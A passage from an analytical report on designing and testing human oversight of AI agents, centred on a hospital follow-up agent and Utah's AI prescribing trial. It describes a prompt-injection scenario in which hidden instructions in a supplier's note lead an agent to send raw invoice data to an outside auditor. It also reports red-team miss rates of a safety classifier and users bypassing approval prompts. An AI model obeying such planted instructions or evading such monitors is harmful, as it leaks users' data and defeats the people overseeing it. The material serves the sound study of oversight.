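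The vendor also decides how to respond to the results. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that when reviewers thought the AI had been overcautious, the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be the right response, since needless referrals delay treatment, but Doctronic would also gain from it. A regulator can reduce this conflict of interest by setting the required result in advance. For a second trial, with Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires a rate of agreement between doctors and the AI of more than 98 per cent for the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent for the next 1,000. If agreement was measured the same way in both trials, Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall well short.

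A vendor may welcome a human approval step even if it catches very little, because the person who approves every action can take the blame for it. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to both clauses as they applied to the trial, and the state's slides list updated terms among its improvements. When a vendor recommends human approval, the committee should read the contract to see who pays if the human misses something.

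Employers have similar reasons to want fewer controls, or ones that exist in name only. The hospital saves money if clinicians supervise more orders in less time, and it may find it convenient to have a clinician's name on each order. Oskowitz imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they do now. That would appeal to a hospital short of staff, but each patient would get less of a doctor's attention.

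Officials can have interests too, even without money at stake. The Utah legislature created the AI office to run trials like this one, and the office's standing depends partly on their success. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state went further and let an AI system issue first-time prescriptions for acne, though doctors must still review every case. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that one approved use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first imagined. She also considered most of the drugs in the Doctronic trial low risk.

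### How far to discount a request

A claim can be true even when the person making it has an interest in it. Doctors who stood to lose authority raised concerns about heart drugs, and the state then accepted those concerns. When a professional gives a reason that others can check, such as that the agent cannot see kidney results, the committee should check it rather than discount it because of the professional's interest. The committee should apply the discount when it has only a bare request, such as "we need to approve every order."

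How much that request tells the committee depends on how often the experts would make it anyway. Let *N* mean that the control is needed, in the sense that it would reduce harm if people used it well, and *A* that the experts ask for it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

P(*N* given *A*) = P(*A* given *N*) × P(*N*) ÷ [P(*A* given *N*) × P(*N*) + P(*A* given not *N*) × P(not *N*)]

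Suppose the committee starts by giving a control a 50 per cent chance of being needed, and experts ask for such a control 95 per cent of the time when it is needed and 70 per cent of the time when it is not. Their request then raises the probability to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.35), or about 58 per cent. If they asked for unneeded controls only 20 per cent of the time, their request would raise it to about 83 per cent.

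| What the experts do | Probability if they ask for 70% of unneeded controls | Probability if they ask for 20% of unneeded controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the control | 58% | 83% |
| Do not ask for it | 14% | 6% |

When experts who ask to oversee nearly everything don't ask to oversee a particular task, that can be strong evidence that the task doesn't need their oversight. If clinicians who usually want control say that bookings can go through without them, the committee should take that seriously, though it should first check that they are not just avoiding liability.

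Adding more respondents with the same stake helps less than it seems to. If ten clinicians' requests were independent, at the 70 per cent rate they would raise the probability from 50 to about 95 per cent. But clinicians in one hospital share an employer, training and worries, so ten requests may give the committee little more information than one. Surveying a thousand colleagues who share those worries would not solve the problem.

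The committee has so far been 80 per cent confident that approval, used well, reduces harm. If it started from even odds and has no evidence except the clinicians' request, that figure should be closer to 58 per cent. Its confidence in the whole argument would then fall from about 10 to about 7 per cent.

The 95 and 70 per cent figures are made up, but the hospital can make rough estimates. It could describe past projects in which a trial established whether a check prevented harm, leave out the result, and ask clinicians whether they would require the check. The share who require checks that didn't prevent harm is an estimate of the second figure, provided that the cases resemble the agent's work and the clinicians don't know the trial results.

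Where such cases are scarce, the hospital can ask people without a stake, such as recently retired clinicians, who know the work but have no job to lose. If 90 per cent of current staff want to approve bookings and 50 per cent of retired staff do, self-interest may explain part of the gap. Retired staff may also have missed recent changes in the work, or still feel loyal to the profession. Outside organisations can also help. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which has no prescribing income to protect, supported the Utah board's call for suspension, so the call is harder to dismiss as self-interest. But an advocacy group has its own causes and supporters, so its agreement is not conclusive.

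The hospital could also ask doctors and pharmacists whether a person should approve an AI's actions, both in their own work and in each other's, with the same error rates and consequences in every description. If both groups consistently want more human control in their own work than in the other's, they may be protecting their territory. But they may also know about dangers that outsiders overlook, so the hospital should ask them to name those dangers and then check them.

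The hospital could also give each ward a fixed number of staff hours and let clinicians choose between spending them on approving orders and on seeing patients. Clinicians who still choose approval probably believe in it more strongly than those who only tick a box to request it. But they might also give up time with patients to protect their jobs. To measure the effect of this self-interest, the hospital could promise a random half of the clinicians, in terms it will honour, that nobody will lose pay or a post if the agent works without approval. If 85 per cent of the others ask for the approval step and only 60 per cent of those with the promise do, fear for their jobs probably accounts for about 25 percentage points of the demand.

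## Test the requested control against alternatives

The hospital committee's confidence that it should require per-action approval has fallen to about 7 per cent because it had to multiply three guesses: whether clinicians would use the approval step, whether they would keep using it well, and whether that would prevent harm. A trial can replace those guesses with one measurement. If the results left the committee 90 per cent confident that approval reduces harm on its wards, and it was still 80 per cent confident that it should require a control that reduces harm, its confidence in the mandate would be 72 per cent. The trial might also show that approval does not reduce harm, or that a control nobody asked for works better.

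### Which controls to compare

The trial has to include the control that clinicians requested and at least one realistic alternative. For the follow-up agent, the hospital could randomly assign wards to four arrangements:

- clinicians approve every order;
- clinicians approve only the orders that a filter picks out as risky, and a colleague reviews a sample of the others the next day;
- the agent works without any added control, though clinicians can still cancel its orders;
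- clinicians arrange follow-up themselves, without the agent.

Running the agent without added control is acceptable for bookings, where a phone call can fix a mistake, but not for scans that could injure someone. For such scans, the agent can propose orders that nobody carries out, and a panel can judge what would have happened. Randomising wards is better than randomising single orders, because a clinician who had to approve only some orders would carry her fatigue from one arrangement into the other. A hospital with only a few wards should have each ward try every arrangement, in random order.

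The hospital then has to measure the harm each control prevents, the sound orders it blocks and the time it takes. Graders should not know which arrangement an order came from, and they should count the harm done by delaying sound orders. For 10,000 orders, of which 100 would harm a patient, the results for three of the arrangements might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Control | Harmful orders stopped | Sound orders blocked | Clinicians' time |
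|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every order | 15 | 300 | 83 hours |
| Approve 1,000 orders chosen by a filter | 24 | 50 | 17 hours |
| No added control | 0 | 0 | 0 hours |

If the trial had only compared requiring approval for every order with having no control, the committee would have had to decide whether stopping 15 harmful orders was worth 300 delays and 83 hours of work. Because the trial also included the filter, which stopped more harmful orders with fewer delays and less work, the committee can reject the approval requirement without settling that question.

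Trials like this are expensive. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast them with checklists, on which an auditor confirms, for example, that a stop button exists and that overseers have been trained. A system can pass such a checklist even if its overseers catch nothing. Trials measure effectiveness directly, but they need specialist skills, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them as the AI and the staff change. Some harms also lack an agreed standard to grade against. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, such as by running a trial when a checklist is inconclusive. A group of hospitals or a standards body could share the cost.

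### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example for the committee to follow comes from breast screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Like per-action approval, this safeguard takes a great deal of professional time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

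| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The trial therefore covered harm, false alarms and time, which is everything the committee needs to know.

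The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was "non-inferior" to standard reading, which they defined as no more than 20 per cent more interval cancers. The result met that standard, since 18 per cent is just inside the limit.

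A committee that wants to replace a burdensome control with a lighter one should usually ask the same question, and it must choose the limit before seeing the data. The choice is partly a value judgement. In the Swedish trial, a limit of 20 per cent means accepting up to about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women in exchange for nearly halving the reading work. Patients have at least as much right as radiologists to say whether that exchange is fair.

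The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers seem unlikely to have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused illness, and treating those does harm. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

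The trial shows that researchers can test a standard safeguard without first abandoning it. The programme kept double reading for some examinations, and the researchers checked safety after the first 80,033 women. They found that detection had not fallen and that the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. The hospital should plan a similar early check and decide beforehand what result would stop its own trial.

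At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so it is not evidence for removing radiologists. It also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it cannot show how well a single radiologist would do without the AI's help. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, which came closer to testing screening without radiologists. Detection was non-inferior when AI replaced one of two radiologists and also when AI read alone, finding 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists. But this was a paired study, in which the same women's images went through each arrangement, so it compared what the readers found and could not follow a separate group of women screened only by AI.

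A trial can also take too long. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its interval cancer results came out in January 2026. The hospital's agent could go through many versions in that time. The committee should choose outcomes it can measure within weeks, such as a panel's grading of each order, and repeat a smaller test after major updates to the agent.

### When people choose their own control

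Letting each ward choose its own arrangement and comparing the results would be cheaper. Anthropic published a comparison of this kind for flagged Claude Code sessions. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The sessions dated from May and June 2026, and all came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a business's live database.

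The gap might mean that automated checks prevent more harm than people do. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports this interpretation. But the gap could also appear if both controls were equally good.

The kind of work affects the score, since a session that never touches a live system can hardly score 7. If users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual approval will be more common in sessions where serious harm is possible. Similarly, if a hospital's most dangerous wards chose manual approval, it would look harmful there even if it was saving lives.

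The users differed as well. Auto mode was not yet the default, so users had to turn it on. Those who did may have been experienced programmers who gave clearer instructions and kept better backups. They may equally have been impatient and taken more risks, in which case the comparison makes auto mode look worse than it is.

Flagging alone can produce the gap, even if the risk per session is identical in both modes. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged all the harmful sessions plus enough harmless ones to make 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. This could happen if, for example, a dangerous command that the classifier blocked was enough to get a session flagged. The percentages alone can't rule this out, even though the gap appeared at every level of severity,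 because flagging more harmless sessions lowers the rate at every level.

A better comparison would randomly assign each willing user to one mode for a few weeks, then grade a random sample of all their sessions, flagged or not. It would also count the useful work that each control stopped. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. Judging that claim requires knowing how many of the blocks were correct and how many stopped useful work.

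### One approval step, four screens

Randomisation does not help if the trial tests a bad version of the requested control. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four screens for approving an AI agent's actions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

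Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one screen to make 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half the requests were malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
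| The same facts, with the combined effect put into one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

All four screens ask people to approve each action, but people stopped 45 per cent of unsafe requests with the barest screen and 76 per cent with the last one. A clinician who says in a survey that she wants to approve every order has not said which of these she means. A hospital that tested only the barest screen could wrongly conclude that approval itself was the problem.

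Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the information better may also have helped, but this is less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the combined statement than with the log, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues tested only 20 people per screen and did not preregister their analysis.

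The better screens took more time and stopped more good work. Suppose a clinician sees 200 orders a shift, two of them harmful. At the study's rates, moving from the barest screen to the last one would stop about 0.6 more harmful orders per shift, block about 12 more sound ones and take nearly an hour longer. This estimate may be too favourable, because half the requests in the study were malicious, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay suspicious. On a ward where 99 orders in 100 are sound, clinicians would probably miss more of the harmful ones.

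The combined statement might help with the patient who receives four separate orders for a repeat scan, because the screen could show that this order would be the fourth. But the study found no advantage over the log when the violation depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the combined statement.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind the screen as a control on its own. It tracks where each file came from and can block an action without asking anyone. In simulations with two AI models, it cut the malicious runs in which an unauthorised action went ahead from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. But the software needs a full record of what the agent has done. When the record was incomplete, it blocked the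 many actions it could not judge, and only 77 per cent of legitimate runs finished. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person. They did not test this, but it would be a good alternative to include in the hospital's trial.

### Does adding a person help?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people and AI working together with each working alone, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely performance varies, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This contradicts the usual assumption that the combination will do better than either alone.

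Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent and the two together with 69 per cent, so adding people made the AI's results worse. For photographs of birds, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Across all the experiments, the combination gained 0.46 over the better of the two when people were stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

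Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The loss has since reappeared with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers' checks on the agents' work were small, and the experiments measured speed, accuracy and quality on many different tasks, not harm to patients. The averages are a poor guide to what would happen at the hospital, but they show why the choice of comparison matters. If the committee's only comparison is between wards using the agent under approval and clinicians working unaided,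 approval will probably look like a success, even if the agent would have done better without it.

The same research suggests designs to try. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests giving people both explanations from the AI and feedback on how their decisions turned out. The hospital could test this by showing clinicians each week which of the orders they refused had been sound.

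People can also add a great deal when they know things the AI does not. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American child protection agency, where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal from home. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children in these families, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that it let them concentrate on the current allegation and on what had changed in the family.

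Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers who had the score did better than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly because a group without human decision makers was legally and practically impossible. The outcome was measured from hospital records rather than the agency's own judgement of its work, and the committee should look for a similarly independent measure.

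If the law requires a human overseer, nobody may ever find out whether the overseer helps. Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool because an official will check it, then blame the official when it fails. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the tool, and to monitor it afterwards.

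The child protection trial shows that people can oversee an algorithm well. It does not weaken Green's demand for evidence, because it is the kind of evidence he asks for. His argument is also the reason the hospital trial should keep a group of wards without the agent. Suppose approval halves the harm the agent does, but patients still fare worse than when clinicians arranged follow-up themselves. Without those wards for comparison, the result would look like a success for approval, and managers could cite it to keep an agent the hospital should not use.

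### Sixty catches in a row

A trial may also produce a result that looks perfect. Suppose the hospital seeds 60 faulty orders and clinicians stop them all. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance of *n* catches in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

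With 60 catches and no misses, the committee can be 95 per cent confident that clinicians miss no more than about 5 per cent of such faults. With only ten catches and no misses, that limit would be about 26 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes 300 catches without a miss.

Doctors use this rule for side effects and surgical complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 reminder in the *BMJ*, addresses surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in a series of operations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of a report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

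The test is hard to pass. Clinicians who miss only 1 per cent of faults would still have a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one fault out of 60. The committee shouldn't repeat the test until there are no misses, because even a poor control will eventually pass. It could decide in advance to allow one miss, but it would then need about 95 faults to establish the same 5 per cent limit.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Anthropic commissioned a test of hidden malicious instructions in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its current models in auto mode. The rule gives an upper limit of about 0.4 per cent on the success rate. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If a scenario that fails once nearly always fails, the test had in effect only 72 trials, and the limit is about 4 per cent. A test of clinicians that used sixty copies of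 the same wrong-patient order would have the same problem. The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model, so an attacker who adapted to the current ones might do better.

Seeded errors also have to look real. Airports use them routinely, because real bombs are too rare to keep security staff alert or to measure their performance. Software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags, and under EU rules many airports retrain staff who find too few of them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines an airport where staff found 88 per cent of these images. Fifty-one of the staff rated a sample and judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for images projected onto loose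 items in trays but only 8 per cent for bags. If staff recognise some of the images as fake, the 88 per cent overstates how many real weapons they would find. The hospital should ask a few clinicians outside the trial to pick out the seeded orders from real ones, and replace those that are easy to spot.

### Harms too rare or too grave for a trial

Some harms are so rare that no hospital could compare their rates directly. If the agent caused a serious injury once in 10,000 orders, a trial would need about 470,000 orders in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a control had halved the rate. Even the Swedish trial, with 106,000 women, could not establish whether interval cancers had gone up or down, though they affected nearly two in every 1,000.

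The committee can instead measure how often the agent proposes a potentially fatal order and how often the control misses one. Suppose that reviewers find no such proposal in a log of 300,000 orders, and that clinicians catch all 60 realistic ones planted to test them. The 3/*n* rule then gives upper limits of one potentially fatal proposal in 100,000 orders and one miss in 20. If both limits hold, at most one order in two million would be potentially fatal and get past the clinicians. The committee can be at least 90 per cent confident that both do.

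However, multiplying the two limits assumes that the agent's real mistakes are no harder to catch than the seeded ones. They may be harder, since nobody thinks to seed the strangest mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the commands that the classifier missed also seemed harder for people to recognise.

Outside attackers can find some of the missing cases. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns that 7 per cent is not the rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. The hospital could ask pharmacists and safety staff to invent orders that would get past its clinicians. These orders would reveal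 weaknesses in the control, but not how often they would matter.

When a single failure would be intolerable, the trial should not include an unprotected group. Every ward can keep the existing safeguard while the hospital randomises additions to it, such as a second reviewer or an automatic block, and compares how many seeded faults get through. For a few orders, even a 5 per cent miss rate is too high, and showing that clinicians do much better than that would take hundreds of seeded faults. The hospital can bar the agent from writing those orders, so that a clinician has to write them.

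## Write the requirement and the conditions for changing it

After a trial, the hospital committee will know roughly how many harmful orders each control stops on its wards. It then has to use this to write a rule that managers can follow and inspectors can check, and decide how much weight to give the clinicians' original request, given the many reasons to doubt their forecasts.

### Why the clinicians' wishes still count

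Clinicians will have to answer for what happens. If a clinician says she can't take responsibility for orders she never saw, the hospital should either show her the orders or stop holding her responsible. Her objection is fair even if she would be bad at catching errors.

Clinicians can also defeat a control they dislike. Most Claude Code users bypassed the prompts for shell commands or told the agent not to ask again, and clinicians can do much the same by approving orders in bulk. If they think a control is pointless, it may well fail within months, even if it worked well in the trial. Their enthusiasm for a control is weaker evidence that it will last, since people also abandon controls they asked for.

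A profession also has a claim to be heard when its work is about to change. The state did not consult the Utah Medical Licensing Board before the prescription trial began. It consulted medical specialists of its own choosing, but they are no substitute for the body that advises it on licensing doctors. After the board objected, the Utah Department of Commerce invited it to examine the trial data and comment on future proposals, and Fierce Healthcare reports that they have since formed a joint working group. The board got access to the evidence and a reasoned reply, but no veto. The hospital could offer its clinicians the same, along with design workshops like those run by Faas and colleagues, where overseers can shape the screen they will use.

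Finally, some answers are value judgements that no trial can settle, such as whether software should write the letter telling a patient she has cancer, or how many delayed scans are acceptable to prevent one injury. The clinicians' views deserve weight here as values, however accurate their forecasts have been, but other people have an equal say.

### The people nobody surveyed

Patients suffer when harmful orders get through and when clinicians block sound ones. In the invented trial, requiring clinicians to approve every order stopped 15 harmful orders and blocked 300 sound ones. That result might reassure clinicians but not the 300 patients waiting for a test.

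Utah's trial began with a problem of this kind. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published by JAMA Health Forum, lists provider shortages and cost among the obstacles to renewing a prescription. Doctronic's proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to its agreement, says that all but five of the state's counties lack primary care doctors in at least some areas. Doctronic profits from this argument, but patients in those counties would have trouble seeing a doctor no matter who made it.

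The committee shouldn't assume that patients want less control than clinicians do. In the experiment on diagnosing a rash, a clinician's presence made people considerably more likely to choose a visit. Under Utah's terms, any patient can ask for a doctor's review at any point and a pharmacist can send any AI renewal to a doctor, so everybody doesn't have to get the same level of human review. The hospital could copy this, though the right to ask only helps patients who know they have it.

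EU law gives affected people a small place in the process. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and some private ones must assess which groups a high-risk system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that this assessment happens once or periodically, while an agent's behaviour may keep changing. Listing a group also isn't the same as asking its members what they want. The hospital should put patients on the committee so they can help decide how much delay is acceptable, though they don't need to vote on the screen layout.

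### Three forms of rule

The committee could prescribe a control, such as per-action approval. It could instead write a performance-based requirement, which states what oversight must achieve but not which controls to use. Or it could combine the two by requiring approval only for irreversible actions.

| Form of rule | What an inspector checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every order | That orders wait for a clinician, and that the log is complete | Clinicians approve without reading |
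| Minimum result, by any method | Test results | The hospital or vendor makes the test easy |
| Approval of irreversible orders only | The list of such orders, and the log | Someone leaves a dangerous order off the list |

A prescribed control is the easiest to enforce because the inspector needs no statistics and, after an accident, everyone knows who approved the order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. A hospital could also satisfy the rule with the worst of the four approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes a similar point about Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The article is most naturally read as requiring a person to take part in certain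 decisions, but a person who monitors the system effectively may protect people better than one who merely stamps each decision.

Under the heading "It's too early to mandate specific interaction patterns", Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action because experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring and intervening. This argument infers what a rule should contain from what overseers do, and that inference needs as much checking as one from what they say. Anthropic's alternative test, whether people are in a position to intervene effectively, is better but easy to apply too generously. The paid testers in Anthropic's own experiment were in a position to stop a dangerous command, and most of them approved it.

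A performance-based requirement would address that problem directly. It also fits the harm-based definition of effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues use. The hospital could meet the requirement with a filter, a clearer screen or a second reviewer, and could switch when a better option became available.

The requirement is hard to enforce. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes the AI Act's oversight article as a capability standard, which requires that a person be able to override the system, and argues that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. A detection rate is easier to verify, but someone has to run the tests, and a small clinic may be unable to afford them.

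People can also game a performance measure. A hospital that must stop a set share of seeded errors could seed obvious ones, warn staff the week before, or tell clinicians to refuse any doubtful order. A vendor could make its agent look more reliable by having it hand every difficult case to a doctor. To make gaming harder, an outside reviewer can write the errors and hold the answer key, and the rule can also count sound orders that clinicians refuse and cases that the agent hands over.

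Even an accurate measure of ordinary use can miss a weakness. According to News From The States in April, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents from its trial, but outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

The mixed rule keeps human approval for actions that cannot be undone. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government body for digital policy, recommends a broader requirement in its framework for AI agents. It calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that users set.

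Requiring clinicians to approve irreversible actions is attractive because such actions may be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by agents on its public platform were irreversible. At that rate, a clinician whose agent proposes 200 orders a shift would have to approve one or two. The hospital's figure would probably be much higher, because almost half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where people can often undo a change. The estimate may also be inaccurate because Claude classified each action without access to the whole session.

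The rule should treat an order as "irreversible" if staff would be unlikely to notice and undo a mistake before it did harm. A sent letter or a dose of radiation can't be taken back, and a booking for the wrong clinic is easy to cancel only if someone notices before the patient travels there. Clinicians and patients should draw up the list of such orders, because the vendor gains from keeping it short. For orders that are harmless one at a time, like the four repeat scans, a clinician could approve a plan for the patient's whole follow-up, as Anthropic lets Claude Code users do for a programming task.

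### The ability to intervene

Under the mixed rule, most orders go ahead without approval, so clinicians need a good way to intervene. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes making the ability to intervene a separate design requirement. He uses "intervention" to mean a temporary change to what an automated system does, after which the system resumes by itself. It differs from an emergency stop, which ends the process, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently.

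His main example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of small children coming can pause the car until they have passed. She can also steer it herself for a moment, or tell it to keep further away from a tree this time. The interface should show her which interventions are possible, make them quick to start and revise, and make it obvious when the car has taken over again.

A clinician using the follow-up agent might suspend all scans for one patient until his kidney results arrived. The agent would carry on with his other appointments and resume ordering scans once the results were in. A plain approval prompt can't do this, because it only lets her refuse each scan as it comes up.

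Herrmann's proposal is conceptual, and he reports no experiment on whether such interfaces reduce harm. An intervention also depends on someone noticing a problem, so it can't replace approval where a mistake would be grave and hard to spot. Herrmann also argues that users should not have to monitor the AI in detail or intervene routinely, and that if they do, the organisation should replace or reconfigure it. If clinicians keep suspending the same kind of scan, the committee should treat that as a warning sign that the hospital needs to fix the agent.

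### When an agent has earned more freedom

In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that organisations can relax approval requirements if agents show that they are reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They advise developers to base that decision on data about the agent's performance.

The *Singapore Consensus* is closer to Anthropic's position than it first appears. Both expect people to stop approving every action, and Gabriel Nicholas of Anthropic contributed to both documents. They differ over who has to produce evidence. Under the *Singapore Consensus*, people keep approving actions until the agent has shown that it can do without approval. Anthropic puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to require approval. For a hospital, the first approach is safer when mistakes are grave, and the second makes sense when mistakes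 are mild and delay does real harm.

Bengio and colleagues do not say how reliable an agent has to be. Utah's agreement with Doctronic named benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but set no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce set pass marks for the later trial with Legion Health. The first stage requires more than 98 per cent agreement over 250 requests, so doctors can disagree with the AI at most four times. An AI that doctors would disagree with 3 per cent of the time in the long run would still pass this stage by luck about one time in eight, though the second stage is much harder to pass by luck.

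Agreement is a risky measure for this purpose because it rises when reviewers stop paying attention. A rule that relaxes the approval requirement once agreement is high could therefore remove that requirement first where doctors check least. One remedy, listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Deliberately planted errors would also expose a reviewer who agrees with everything.

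An independent body could do some of this work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates", which a third party would issue to developers to describe how an agent behaves. Such a certificate could help the committee choose an agent, but it could not measure how well clinicians on a busy ward would catch that agent's mistakes.

### From "we want to approve every action" to a clause

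Before drafting, the committee asks the clinicians who wanted per-action approval why they wanted it and sorts their reasons. The reasons in this table and all the figures in the example that follows are invented.

| A clinician's reason | Kind of answer | What the committee does |
|---|---|---|
| "A person should break bad news" | Value | Asks patients too, then bars the agent from writing such letters |
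| "It books scans before the kidney results are back" | Experience | Checks the log, then requires approval for those scans |
| "I would read every prompt" | Forecast | Relies on the trial's detection rate instead |
| "Approval stops mistakes" | Causal claim | Compares the trial's results for each control |
| "I'll be blamed for orders I never saw" | Interest | Has the hospital accept liability for them in writing |

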